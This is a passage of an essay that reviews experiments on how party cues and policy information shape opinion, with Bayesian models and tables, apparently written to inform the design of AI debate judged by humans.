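If party cues save effort, people who see one should read less closely. Bullock could test this on thousands of people, far more than the 28 students in Cohen's earlier test.

Readers who saw a party cue did about as well on the factual questions as readers who did not, in both experiments and in both parties. In the second experiment they were slightly less likely to remember the number of recipients and slightly more likely to remember the income limit and the direction of the bill, but none of these differences was statistically significant. A sample this size will usually detect a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, so any loss of attention must have been slight.

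The second experiment added two measures of how deeply people had processed the policy: how long they spent on the article and how many thoughts they listed about it afterward. Average reading times ranged from about two and a half minutes to just under four, enough to read 640 words at an ordinary pace. Bullock concluded from the three measures together that party cues do not inhibit thinking about policy.

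That leaves open whether people who think more follow their party less. To find out, Bullock compared close readers, who ranked in the top third on all three measures, with superficial readers, who ranked in the bottom third on all three. Among Republicans, adding the cue moved close readers by 0.32 points, superficial readers by 0.30 and everyone in between by 0.41, and the differences between these groups were well within the margin of error. However, close readers responded more strongly to the policy, preferring the expansion by 0.8 points, while superficial readers had almost no preference.

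For Republicans who read carefully, content may well have outweighed the cue even in the second experiment. The cue's effect of 0.32 points becomes 0.5 when scaled up to a full reversal. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the estimate for content is imprecise and Bullock did not assign anyone to read carefully. People who chose to spend longer on a story about Medicaid may have already cared more about Medicaid. The pattern also did not hold among careful readers who scored high on need for cognition, who seem to have held their party's view of the issue before reading.

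The results for need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking, did not support the effort-saving account either. If cues substitute for thought, people who enjoy thinking should rely on them less. But in the first experiment, the Democrats who enjoyed thinking most responded more to their party's support for the bill, although the second experiment did not clearly repeat this pattern. Bullock concluded that need for cognition strongly affects how people respond to policy, but has a weaker and less consistent effect on how they respond to cues. In later experiments, Tappin and McKay also found that effortful thinking alone did not weaken the influence of party cues.

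### Does the amount of information explain the disagreement?

Bullock explains his disagreement with Cohen by arguing that people rarely know much about a policy, in experiments or in life. In his account, they follow their party when they have little else to go on, but a reasonable amount of information about the policy affects them "at least as much" as the party cue does.

To support this he reviewed the six earlier designs that allowed some estimate of both effects. Party cues had moved opinion by anywhere from 3 to 43 percent of the scale and policy content by 1 to 28 percent. These ranges leave out a study by Michael Tomz and Robert van Houweling, which measured something different: how much a party label helps candidates who take vague positions. Ellen Riggle and colleagues (1992) had students judge candidates from their party and a list of their votes, and the other four are the studies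 by Cohen, Berinsky, Arceneaux and Rahn. Setting the results beside the amount of text about the policy gives a rough test of the explanation:

| Study | What people read about policy | Effect of party cue | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riggle, one candidate | One line on each of six policies | 3% | 23% |
| Riggle, two candidates | One line on each of six policies | 10% | 1–2% |
| Rahn | One to three sentences on each of six issues | 7% | 11–14% without party labels, 1–6% with them |
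| Berinsky | One to three sentences | 12–22% | 5–12% |
| Arceneaux | Two or three sentences | 17% or 27% | 4% or 28% |
| Cohen | One or two paragraphs | 25–43% | 15–21% |
| Bullock | Ten paragraphs | 9–11% | 21–28% |

Bullock's study fits the explanation, since its participants read the most text and policy content clearly influenced them more than party did. The earlier studies fit it less well. Cohen's students had more to read about a single policy than Berinsky's or Arceneaux's participants, yet they followed their party the most. In both of Riggle's studies, students saw the same brief lists about each candidate, but the result reversed with the number of candidates. A candidate's voting record mattered far more than his party when students judged one candidate, and hardly mattered when they compared two.

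The studies also differ in subject, participants and how far apart the policies were, and any of these differences could hide a real effect of information. No study in the table gave some people a short description of a policy and others a long one. The claim that more information leads people to give policy content more weight relative to party endorsements rests on comparing Bullock's experiments with everyone else's, which differ in much more than the length of the description.

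### Information about real ballot measures

Bullock invented his bill and varied what it did. In a referendum, the proposal's text is fixed, and the question is whether learning more about it changes voters' minds. Boudreau and MacKenzie (2014), in *Informing the Electorate?*, studied this with survey experiments on initiatives in an actual election. Some people received the parties' positions, some received policy information, some received both and some received neither.

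Unlike Bullock's design, this one includes a group that saw the cue without the information, and it comes closer to testing argument. Boudreau and MacKenzie found that people who knew their party's position still took the policy information into account, and moved away from their party when the information gave them a compelling reason.

The result contradicts the claim that people ignore everything else once they know their party's position. It doesn't show that the information outweighed the cue, because a shift away from a party's position can be large or small. According to *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, the information was also one-sided. A voter who hears only the case against the party's position can move away from it more easily than one who also hears a good reply.

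*Wanting What Is Fair* (2018) reports a second pair of experiments by the same researchers, with different results. They concerned two tax proposals in California's 2012 election: a progressive income tax and an increase in the sales tax, which falls more heavily on the poor. The experiments again used four groups, but this time the information was about rising income inequality in the state. The information alone brought people's opinions on the taxes closer to their stated wish for less inequality. When people also saw party cues, on average they no longer responded to the information.

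Boudreau and MacKenzie used response times to investigate why. Reading unwelcome facts and arguing against them should slow people's answers, while using the party's position as a shortcut should speed them up. The response times suggested that people were using the shortcut. This is in tension with Bullock's finding that cues did not reduce attention, though answering a survey question about a tax is a different task from reading a news story that might be followed by a quiz.

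In one group, people who wanted less inequality than they believed existed, the information raised support for the income tax even when their own party opposed it. They had a reason to read the facts, which served a goal they already had, but they may also have differed from other members of their party in ways the experiment did not control for.

The outcomes may differ because the studies gave people different kinds of information. In the earlier study, people learned about the initiatives themselves. A figure on inequality describes a problem, but the reader still has to work out that a particular tax would reduce it. Readers can rely on a party's endorsement instead of working this out. If this is right, information competes best with a party cue when it is directly about what the policy would do, as nearly all of Bullock's ten paragraphs were. These studies did not test the two kinds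 of information against each other, and they also covered different issues.

### How far these results answer Cohen

Cohen's boldest claim was that a policy's content stops mattering once people know where the parties stand. Bullock's results for Democrats are strong evidence against this as a general rule. Their preference for an expansion over a cut was about equally strong whatever the parties had said, and *Informing the Electorate?* reports a compatible result with real proposals.

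The weaker claim, that party can outweigh policy, still holds for some people and issues. It held for Republicans in Bullock's second experiment, which used an issue that divided the party's voters and on which many disagreed with its usual position. Cohen's conservatives already leaned toward their party's usual position on welfare. Without party endorsements, they preferred the stringent plan by 1.71 points, while Bullock's Republicans preferred to expand Medicaid. The change of issue can't fully explain the different results, because Smith and colleagues also used welfare plans and found that content outweighed party among both Republicans and Democrats.

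Bullock's design also made it easier for policy content to affect readers' opinions. His two policies changed current law in opposite directions, and the story stated the current rule beside most of the changes. Cohen's two plans both paid benefits to poor families, but in different amounts. Among readers who saw no party cue, switching between Cohen's plans moved liberals by 24 percent of the scale, while switching between Bullock's policies moved Democrats by about 43 percent.

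The cue's effect changed even more between the two studies. Cohen's bare cue, without the politicians' quotations, lowered liberals' support for the generous plan by 1.13 points. When Bullock told Democrats that their party opposed the bill, ratings fell by about 0.2 points in the second experiment, before scaling. A cue that seemed about as strong had less than a fifth of the effect. The longer article may be the reason, as Bullock argues, but his participants were also less extreme than Cohen's. He had far more of them, too, and small studies tend to overestimate effects.

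## Do arguments weaken the party cue or only add to it?

Bullock thought that the policy moved his readers more than their party did because the article gave them so much information about it. If so, a party cue should move people less when they know more about the policy, and b3, the interaction term in the equation introduced earlier, should be negative. Two later projects tested this, and their results seem to conflict. Tappin and McKay found that policy information weakened the effect of the party cue. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand set arguments against a cue in an experiment and found that the two effects were additive, meaning that the arguments did not weaken the cue's effect.

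### Shortcut or loyalty

One theory is that people use a party cue as a shortcut, in place of facts they don't have. It goes back to the economist Anthony Downs, who wrote in 1957 that voters can't be experts on every policy and so rely on people who share their goals. The rival theory is that people follow the cue out of loyalty. It comes from *The American Voter*, a 1960 book by Angus Campbell and colleagues, which treats party identification as a lasting emotional attachment to a group.

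Leeper and Slothuus (2014), in *Political Parties, Motivated Reasoning, and Public Opinion Formation*, argue that people can follow a cue for either reason with little thought or with a lot:

| | Wants an accurate opinion | Wants to side with the party |
|---|---|---|
| Little effort | Adopts the position of a like-minded party | Goes along with the group |
| More effort | Works out from the party label what the policy probably does | Looks for reasons to justify the party's position |

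A European voter who learns that the Social Democrats support a bill may infer that it helps people on low incomes. That inference takes some thought, and it gives the cue more influence. A loyal partisan who dislikes their party's proposal may also think hard to find a reason to accept it.

The table is hard to reconcile with *dual-process theory*, which many researchers have used to explain party cues. The theory holds that people form judgments either through heuristic processing, where they apply a simple rule such as trusting a familiar source, or through systematic processing, where they examine the substance. A person who thinks harder should therefore rely less on the party. Leeper and Slothuus's scheme gives reason to expect this only if the extra thought goes into the policy itself.

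The loyalty theory also has a stronger form, in which the cue distorts how people treat evidence. Ferrari describes experiments in which Charles Taber and Milton Lodge told participants to put their feelings aside and judge political arguments objectively. Participants still rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger, and they worked harder to find objections to the ones they disagreed with. If a party cue triggers the same reaction, an argument against the party's position should persuade people less once they know what that position is.

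### How much a shortcut is worth to an informed reader

A small model makes the shortcut theory's prediction exact. Suppose a reader wants to know how much she would like a bill if she fully understood it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Her starting guess is 4. Her party's support for the bill suggests 6, and its opposition would suggest 2. She also reads something about the bill that points to a value x. Each of these is an imperfect guide, and its *precision* is one divided by the variance of its error. If the errors are independent and follow the normal distribution, Bayes' rule gives her best estimate as an average weighted by precision:

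opinion = (p0 × 4 + pc × cue + pi × x) / (p0 + pc + pi)

Here p0 is the precision of her starting guess, pc that of the cue and pi that of the information. The cue's weight is pc / (p0 + pc + pi). Better information raises pi, which enlarges the denominator and shrinks the weight. If p0 and pc are both 1, the results are:

| Precision of the policy information | Weight on the cue | Effect of reversing the cue |
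|---|---|---|
| 0 (no information) | 1/2 | 2.0 points |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1.3 points |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.0 point |
| 8 | 1/10 | 0.4 points |

In this model, information weakens the party cue but doesn't eliminate it, because the reader can still learn something from the party's position. The cue would become useless only if the information were perfect or if the party had based its position on the same facts the reader now has.

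In the simplest version of the loyalty theory, by contrast, the last column would show the same number in every row.

People only approximate the Bayesian reader. *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues* reports that even state legislators made less accurate judgments when they saw more cues of low predictive value. A reader who weighted each cue by its precision would have given those cues almost no weight, so seeing them would not have made the reader's judgments less accurate.

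### Arguments against Trump and Biden

The experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand appears in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. According to an article by Rand and Tappin for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, the researchers surveyed more than 5,000 Americans in September 2021, all of them Republicans who had voted for Donald Trump or Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden. Each person gave an opinion on 5 of 24 issues, including the death penalty, assisted suicide, the estate tax and tariffs on Chinese imports.

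Before answering, each participant saw their party leader's position, a message arguing against it, both, or neither. One question was whether the military should be allowed to waterboard suspected terrorists. Some Trump voters first read a paragraph citing a 2014 Senate report, which found that such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence. The paragraph ended with the question of whether it was worth breaking international law "for mainly useless information". Some of these readers also learned that Trump had endorsed the techniques.

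As in a debate, the policy stays fixed and only the case against it varies. The experiment is also much broader than Berinsky's, and because it uses 48 messages, the result doesn't depend on how well any one paragraph is written.

Both the cue and the message moved opinion, and on many issues the cue moved it more. But the messages were about as persuasive among people who had been reminded that their leader disagreed as among people who had not. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand had expected the cue to make people less receptive to the messages, but they report that it did not do so in any demographic group or across the range of issues.

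Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently reproduced the main results and found that they held under several additional checks. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely. But a reproduction isn't a new experiment, so it can't show whether the results would be similar with other people or other messages.

The result counts against the stronger form of the loyalty theory. Trump voters who had just read that Trump supported waterboarding had a strong motive to dismiss the Senate report, but on average they didn't. The result is still consistent with the simpler form, in which loyalty adds a fixed amount of support. Rand and Tappin favor the interpretation that people treated the leader's position as evidence, but loyalty could produce the same additive pattern.

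These are also short-run effects. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt (2021) told American adults where Trump and Barack Obama stood on five issues and asked 773 of them for their opinions three days later. About 48 percent of the cue's original effect remained, with a wide margin of error (10 to 84 percent). Some participants had given no opinion the first time, so they can't simply have repeated an earlier answer. In a study by Alexander Coppock, a smaller cue effect had vanished after ten days. Newspaper opinion pieces, by contrast, kept about half of their effect for up to a month in experiments by Coppock and colleagues. An argument that moves people less than a cue at first might therefore have the larger effect a month later, although these comparisons involve different issues and different people. The immediate effect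 matters most for a judge who gives a verdict as soon as a debate ends.

### Knowing more and thinking harder

Before Tappin and McKay, most researchers tested the shortcut theory by comparing people who already differed in how much they knew or how much they liked to think, and the results were mixed.

Kam (2005), in *Who Toes the Party Line?*, found strong support for it. She gave 309 students at a Midwestern university a newspaper article about a proposed state ban on food irradiation, an issue on which the parties had no clear positions. Every version contained the same arguments for and against the ban. In one version, Democrats had proposed the ban and Republicans opposed it. In another, the parties were reversed, and a third mentioned only "proponents" and "opponents". Kam also measured how much the students trusted scientific innovation, a value that bears directly on the issue, and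 how politically aware they were. She measured awareness by asking them to name the offices held by four public figures, including Tony Blair and the US chief justice.

The table gives the estimated probability of supporting the ban, after leaving out independents:

| | In-party proposes the ban | Out-party proposes the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Least aware, low trust in science | 61% | 19% |
| Most aware, low trust in science | 81% | 79% |
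| Most aware, high trust in science | 19% | 17% |

Among the least aware students, trust in science hardly mattered, but the party cue made a difference of 42 percentage points for those who distrusted science. Among the most aware, the cue made a difference of two points, and trust in science made a difference of about 62.

These figures are less decisive than they look. They come from a model fitted to 247 students, most of whom knew few of the answers, so the estimates for the most aware students are based on few people. The estimated decline in the cue's effect as awareness rises is 1.8 times its standard error, which is statistically significant only in a one-sided test.

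Everyone in Kam's experiment read the arguments, so it can't show whether the arguments weakened the cue. It does show that a balanced set of arguments isn't enough to cancel the cue among readers who follow politics least. The aware students can't have relied on special knowledge of food irradiation, since the awareness test covered political facts such as Tony Blair's job. More likely, they got more out of the same article, which would have a higher precision for them in the Bayesian model.

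Need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking) predicted nothing in Kam's data. She measured it with only two questions, and the answers didn't agree well with each other, so this result is weak evidence either way.

Bakker, Lelkes and Malka (2020), in *Understanding partisan cue receptivity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a series of survey experiments. They found no evidence that people with low cognitive resources follow party cues most. They found some evidence that people with both strong party identity and high cognitive resources do, though it varied between studies and with how they measured those resources. This fits the bottom right of Leeper and Slothuus's table, where people use their ability to justify siding with the party.

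All these comparisons are hard to interpret because people who know a lot about politics also tend to differ from others in education, interest and party loyalty, any of which might change how they respond to a cue. Tappin and McKay argue that problems with earlier tests had left "a string of mixed results". They ran two large experiments on American adults to measure the separate effects of information and effort. According to the NOMIS Foundation, which supports McKay's research, some participants received factual details about a policy, and others answered under conditions that required more mental effort.

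Policy details weakened the party cue, but more effort did not. Thinking harder about a one-line policy adds no facts, so people who rely on the party because they lack facts have just as much reason to do so afterward. The Bayesian model would predict this, since effort without new information leaves pi at zero. The result also fits Bullock's finding that close readers followed the cue as much as superficial readers did.

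Tappin and McKay caution that some people may have used the details to judge the policy, while others may have searched them for new signs of what people like themselves are supposed to think. A Democrat who reads that a bill would extend Medicaid to more families may recognize it as a Democratic kind of bill. The party label would then have less effect, but party loyalty could still explain much of that person's opinion. The effect of information also varied from issue to issue, so an average across issues may be a poor guide to any one of them.

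### Making the cue less trustworthy

In the Bayesian model, the cue's weight can also fall because the reader comes to see the cue as less reliable. If the reader halves pc and gains no other information, the weight falls from a half to a third. If the reader follows the cue out of loyalty, there is again no reason to expect its weight to change.

Ferrari tested this with a warning. He asked 798 American adults whether they supported eight policies, each described in a line or so. Four were prominent, such as raising the minimum wage by 10 percent, and four were obscure, such as electronic filing systems for government agencies. Some participants first read that their party's members of Congress sometimes support policies that many of the party's voters wouldn't support if they had thought carefully about them, and that the same is true of the other party. The table shows how far a cue raised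 or lowered support, in percentage points, compared with no cue:

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans told that Republicans support the policy | +30 | +17 |
| Democrats told that Republicans support the policy | −20 | −14 |
| Republicans told that Democrats support the policy | −26 | −30 |
| Democrats told that Democrats support the policy | +5 | +6 |

The warning nearly halved the cue's effect on Republicans who learned that their own party supported a policy. The change among Democrats who received the same cue was only marginally significant, and the other two changes could easily be due to chance. Democrats' support had little room to rise when their own party was in favor, because 85 percent already supported the policies. Ferrari acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the warning had no effect on Republicans when Democrats were in favor.

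The evidence is therefore thin. Only one of the four comparisons was clearly significant on its own, and its p-value of 0.016 is slightly above the 0.0125 threshold set by a standard correction for four tests. The rest of the table may be more informative. All participants, warned or not, were asked to think carefully about the policies, and the cue still moved most of them by 14 to 30 points. They had little besides the cue to think about, because the policy description was only one line long.

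Robison, in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, damaged the cue's credibility more directly. In three survey experiments, he told people that their party had taken its position because of lobbying by interest groups and campaign donors, and they followed the cue significantly less. A voter who uses the party as a guide to her own interests should respond this way, because the party now seems to have served someone else's. But the news might also have made people feel less loyal, so the result doesn't rule out the other theory.

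### Can both results be true?

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that the effects of arguments and party cues add together, while Tappin and McKay found that one weakens the other. Because b3 is symmetrical, these results can't both hold for the same people reading the same material about the same issues.

The direction of the argument complicates this. When a cue and an argument both favor a bill, a negative b3 means that each weakens the other. When they point in opposite directions, as they did for the Trump and Biden voters, weakening one means strengthening the other. Here is an invented example, with average support for the leader's position on a scale from 1 to 7:

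| | No message | Opposing message | Effect of message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| Cue, if the two add up | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| Cue, if the message halves the cue's effect | 5.0 | 3.9 | −1.1 |
| Cue, if the cue halves the message's effect | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.3 |

If the message halves the cue's effect, from 1.0 point to 0.5, the message must move people who saw the cue by 1.1 points instead of 0.6. If the cue halves the message's effect, the cue's effect grows from 1.0 to 1.3. The finding that cues "do not diminish" messages therefore rules out only the bottom row. The conflict with Tappin and McKay comes from the further finding that people combined the two as independent pieces of information.

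The kind of material may account for much of the conflict. The messages in the Trump and Biden experiment were one-sided and always opposed the leader, while Tappin and McKay's participants read factual details. The Bayesian reader shows why this could matter. Suppose her starting guess, the cue and the message each have a precision of 1. Her party's support, which points to 6, raises her opinion from 4 to 5 on its own. An opposing message that points to 2 lowers it from 4 to 3 on its own. If she gets both, her opinion is (4 + 6 + 2) / 3 = 4, so the cue raises it from 3 to 4, the same one-point increase as without the message.

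So the result looks perfectly additive, even though the cue's weight has fallen from a half to a third. The message moved her opinion further from the party's position, which offset the cue's lower weight. The cue moved her 1 point in both cases: half of a 2-point distance without the message, and a third of a 3-point distance with it.

If she instead reads a neutral description that points to 4, her opinion is 4 without the cue and (4 + 6 + 4) / 3 = 4.67 with it, so the cue's effect has dropped by a third, to 0.67. The same reader would therefore show an additive result with an opposing message and a weakened cue with a neutral description.

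This explanation is an inference from the model, and neither team has established it. It requires Tappin and McKay's details to have been, on balance, less hostile to the party's position than the persuasive messages. The exact match also depends on the numbers chosen. A message with twice the precision weakens the cue's effect by 17 percent, and one with half the precision strengthens it by 7 percent. Over that range, the departure from additivity is still small enough to miss.

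Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's experiment would have detected a large weakening of the party cue, but it could have missed the modest one that the Bayesian model allows. Participants gave about 25,000 opinions. If these had a standard deviation of 30 percent of the scale and were spread evenly over the four conditions, the standard error of the interaction would be roughly 0.8 percent of the scale. In Tappin and Hewitt's experiment, a cue from party leaders moved opinion by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or 8 percent. If the cue was equally strong in Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's experiment, they would almost certainly have noticed if messages had cut its effect in half, but they would have missed a cut of 17 percent, or 1.4 percent of the scale, about half the time.

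Familiarity with the issue is another possible explanation. Many Americans already have an opinion on the death penalty and know roughly where the parties stand, so a paragraph of argument may add little to what they know. On an obscure policy, the first few facts can make a large difference. Dennis Chong and Kevin Mullinix give an example in a 2019 article for the London School of Economics. Democrats were willing to follow their party whether it favored a sales tax or an income tax, until they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they fall more heavily on people with low incomes. Chong and Mullinix conclude that teaching people about the consequences of unfamiliar policies can counteract partisan bias.

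However, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found the same additive pattern across their issues, some of which must have been less familiar than others. But each issue had only about 1,000 answers, or 260 per condition. Under the same assumptions as before, the standard error of the interaction for a single issue would be nearly 4 percent of the scale, so they could hardly have distinguished an issue where messages halved the cue's effect from one where messages did not change it.

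An additive average could also hide two groups of people. Leeper and Slothuus argue that motives vary across people and situations. If some partisans discounted the messages out of loyalty, while others found them informative and relied less on their leader, the two departures from additivity would offset each other in the average. The published results don't require this explanation, but it would reconcile them with Bakker and colleagues' evidence that some capable people use their abilities to side with the party.

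Of these explanations, the difference in material seems the most promising, because it predicts both results without assuming that either is a fluke. It also suggests a better test, which is to reverse the cue. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand added a cue where there had been none, and in that design an opposing message can hide the cue's loss of weight. Reversing the cue avoids this problem because the gap between a party position that suggests 6 and one that suggests 2 is 4 points whatever else the reader has seen. The effect of the reversal would therefore fall from 2 points to 1.3 with either an opposing message or a neutral description. An experiment could show whether arguments weaken a party cue as much as facts do by reversing the parties' positions and giving some people a description, some an opposing argument and some neither, all on the same issues.

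## What happens when both sides argue and party labels are attached?

In the experiment with Trump and Biden voters, every message argued against the leader's position and went unanswered, whereas in a debate the other side replies. If both sides argue equally well, their arguments' effects on the average reader offset each other, and a party label can then determine the reader's final position even if its effect is small.

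The Bayesian reader introduced earlier shows how matched arguments could change the label's effect. Her starting guess is 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and her party's position suggests either 6 or 2. She also reads one argument that points to 6 and another that points to 2. All four inputs have a precision of 1, so her opinion is their average. If her party supports the bill, her opinion is (4 + 6 + 6 + 2) / 4 = 4.5. If her party opposes it, her opinion is (4 + 2 + 6 + 2) / 4 = 3.5. Without the arguments, she would have been at 5 or 3. The arguments halve the label's effect from 2 points to 1, but the label still determines which side of the midpoint she is on.

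### Balanced arguments without a party label

In political science, *framing* means choosing which consideration to stress. Many early framing experiments gave each participant only one side of an issue. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected in 2004 that citizens usually hear both sides, and they ran experiments in which some participants did. One question was whether to let an extremist group hold a rally. Hearing only about free speech made people more willing to allow it, and hearing only about the risk of violence made them less willing. People who heard both tended to decide according to their own values.

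Two arguments can therefore offset each other on average while still moving individuals. Here is an invented example for HB 593, Bullock's Medicaid bill:

| | No arguments | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who care most about health coverage | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Readers who care most about public spending | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Average of the two groups | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The debate has more than doubled the gap between the groups without changing average support. Since Democrats are more likely to be in the top row and Republicans in the bottom one, readers would also look more partisan, even if the debate never mentioned a party. Different verdicts from Democrats and Republicans therefore would not show that they had followed a party cue. Swapping the party labels on the same debate would separate the effect of the cue from that of readers' values, because the swap leaves those values unchanged.

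In experiments published in 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied what happens when the arguments are unequal. Adults and college students gave their opinions on limits to urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The researchers varied how strong the arguments were, how often people saw them and whether they came from one side or both. Strength mattered more than repetition. Seeing both sides changed the effect of the arguments but didn't eliminate it, so a strong argument could still persuade people when a weaker one opposed it.

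"Strong" here means persuasive. Chong and Druckman chose their arguments by asking other people how effective they were, and people can rate an argument as effective even if it isn't true. Their results suggest that a debate can move opinion when one side has the more convincing case. But AI debate depends on the side with better evidence having the more convincing case, which these results don't show.

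### Two candidates on video

Wendy Rahn's 1993 experiment comes closer to a political debate with labels. *Can Partisan Cues Diminish Democratic Accountability?* (Arceneaux 2007), the single-candidate study mentioned earlier, describes how she showed 162 students and other adults a video of two invented candidates discussing six issues. Each candidate stated a position on each issue in one to three sentences. Rahn told only some viewers which candidate was the Democrat and which was the Republican. She also varied the positions, so that some viewers saw candidates who departed from what people expect of their parties.

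According to Bullock's *Online Appendix to "Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate"*, changing the candidates' positions moved attitudes toward them by 11 to 14 percent of the scale among viewers who didn't know the parties, but by only 1 to 6 percent among viewers who did.

The party labels therefore removed between about half and nearly all of the positions' effect. Bullock found the opposite among his Democratic readers, who preferred a Medicaid expansion about as strongly with party labels as without them.

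Rahn's sample of 162 viewers was small for measuring such a change. If the viewers were spread evenly over four groups and their ratings had a standard deviation of 20 percent of the scale, the effect of changing the positions would have a standard error of about 4.5 points in each half of the sample, and the difference between the halves would have a standard error of about 6.3 points. At the midpoints of the ranges, the effect fell from 12.5 to 3.5 percent, a drop of 9 points or about 1.4 standard errors. Each viewer could rate both candidates, which may have made the real estimates more precise. Still, the experiment is better evidence that labels reduced the effect of positions than of the size of the reduction.

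Rahn found little sign that partisans rated their own party's candidate lower for taking the other party's positions. Arceneaux later found cases in which they did, using a more representative sample of 1,126 adults. His participants read a short mock article, attributed to the *New York Times* website, about a speech by a fictional candidate for Congress. They judged one candidate, while Rahn's viewers saw two, and another set of experiments suggests that this difference matters.

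### One candidate or two

The two 1992 studies by Ellen Riggle and colleagues used 200 and 538 students from an introductory political science course. According to the *Online Appendix*, students who judged a single candidate responded mainly to his voting record, which moved approval by 23 percent, while his party moved it by 3 percent. Among students who compared two candidates, party moved approval by 10 percent and voting records moved it by only 1 to 2 percent.

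Students who compared two candidates had two voting records to read, yet the records influenced them less, so the amount of information can't explain this reversal in the way Bullock's account would predict. The two studies used different students, but *Cognitive strategies and candidate evaluations* reports a similar change within a single survey experiment. People who judged one candidate considered separate pieces of information about him, while people who compared two relied on shortcuts.

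Riggle (1990) had already varied the issue information and the number of candidates in five experiments, reported in *The context of cognition and models of voter choice*. She concluded that the complexity of the task helps determine whether people judge a candidate by individual attributes or by a category such as party. Voters may therefore ignore the issues because candidates are hard to compare on them, rather than out of apathy.

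The two accounts make different predictions about a long debate. If Bullock is right, more information about the policy should give its content more influence relative to the party label. If complexity pushes people toward categories, a debate that gives the judge dozens of claims to compare could make the judge rely more on the label. Both could be true, since ten paragraphs about one bill may be easier to use than two lists of positions. In that case, the effect of a long debate would depend on whether it helps the judge understand the bill or leaves the judge with many competing claims.

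However, people comparing two options don't always give party more weight than content. When Smith and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to choose between two welfare plans, content clearly outweighed party. Those participants could judge the plans on a single question, how generous welfare should be, whereas Riggle's students had to combine six unrelated policies for each candidate.

Riggle and colleagues also tested the effect of candidates' looks. Photographs substantially affected how students judged candidates when they knew nothing else about them, but had no effect when students also knew the candidates' parties and positions. Students thus stopped using looks as a shortcut when they had other information, but they still used party in the two-candidate study, perhaps because it helped them predict what a politician would do.

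### A candidate is more than six positions

That possibility makes these results hard to apply to bills. A candidate who wins will vote on hundreds of questions that never came up in a six-issue debate, and the party label is a good guide to many of those votes. A Democrat who sees a Republican candidate take a few liberal positions can reasonably expect conservative votes on the rest. The candidate may also be saying whatever will win the election. Viewers who give the label a lot of weight may therefore still have listened to the arguments.

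With a bill, readers can read the provisions themselves. The party label can still help them guess at consequences the debate left out, or at what the sponsors plan to do next, but they have less to guess. Rahn's and Riggle's experiments therefore probably overstate how much a label would matter to someone judging HB 593 after a thorough debate.

How a debate uses party labels could also change what the judge evaluates. If it presents one AI as speaking for the Democrats and the other for the Republicans, the judge may compare the speakers much as Rahn's viewers compared candidates, whereas a transcript that only mentions how each party voted still leaves the judge with one bill to assess. The AI systems won't hold office, so the judge couldn't use a debater's party label to predict future votes.

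These experiments also gave people positions with very little reasoning behind them. One to three sentences are enough to state that a candidate opposes a tax, but they leave little room for evidence and none for several rounds of rebuttal. The experiments varied content by switching a candidate from opposition to support, so neither measured whether a better case for the same position would have outweighed the party label.

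### Strong arguments against united parties

Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested that directly with two survey experiments in the United States, reported in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013). One asked about offshore oil and gas drilling, and the other about the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had come to the country as children.

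Participants read one argument for the policy and one against it. Both arguments were strong, both were weak, or one was strong and the other weak. The researchers also varied what participants learned about the parties. Some saw no party endorsements. Others read that Republicans tended to favor drilling and Democrats tended to oppose it, or the reverse for the DREAM Act, but that the parties weren't far apart and each had members on both sides. A third group read the same endorsements, but was told that the parties were far apart and that most members of each party agreed with one another.

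The results were clearest when a strong argument faced a weak one:

| What people learned about the parties | What moved opinion |
|---|---|
| No endorsements | The stronger argument |
| Endorsements, with the parties close together | The stronger argument, even when it opposed the reader's party |
| Endorsements, with the parties far apart | The reader's party, even when its side had the weaker argument |

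Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus also found that when the parties were far apart, people were more confident in the opinions they formed, even though those opinions depended less on the arguments. A judge's confidence would therefore be a poor sign that the verdict was based on the arguments.

Of the studies with human readers, this one most closely resembles a political debate with party labels, because the policy stays fixed, both sides argue, and the party cue varies. It is also the most direct evidence against the idea that a better argument will beat an endorsement. However, the finding rests on only two issues, each with a few short arguments. Readers also saw no replies, so neither side could use a strong argument to show what was wrong with a weak one.

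The party positions also matched the real ones, and many participants must have known them already, so the parties may have influenced even those who saw no endorsements. The experiment measured the effect of reminding people where the parties stood and telling them how divided the parties were. It did not test what would have happened if Democrats had supported drilling.

The result fits the shortcut theory as well as the loyalty theory. A party's position is a more reliable guide to what its voters would want when nearly all its members agree than when they are split, so the cue has higher precision in the Bayesian model. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to her starting guess, the cue and an argument. If the cue's precision rises from 1 to 4, its weight rises from a third to two thirds, and the argument's weight falls from a third to a sixth. Describing the party as united would therefore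 strengthen the cue and weaken the argument even if the reader felt no loyalty to the party. She would still respond a little to the argument, but an experiment of ordinary size could easily miss an effect that small.

A united party may not always have this power. In Bullock's study, Democratic readers still preferred expanding Medicaid when nearly all of their party's legislators voted the other way. But Bullock changed the bill itself, which is likely to move people more than changing the quality of the argument for it.

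The conflict with Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, whose messages were no less persuasive when paired with a leader's cue, is harder to explain away. By 2021, most participants presumably already saw the parties as far apart. If polarization made partisans ignore arguments in general, the messages should have had little effect, but they moved opinion on a much wider range of issues than drilling and the DREAM Act.

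One difference is that nobody defended the leader's position in the 2021 experiment. In the earlier experiment, each party's side always came with at least a weak argument, which may have given loyal readers a respectable reason to stick with their party. If so, even a poor reply to the opposing argument could help a party keep its supporters' agreement. Neither experiment tested this, but a new one could add weak replies to the 48 messages and measure whether the party cue has a larger effect.

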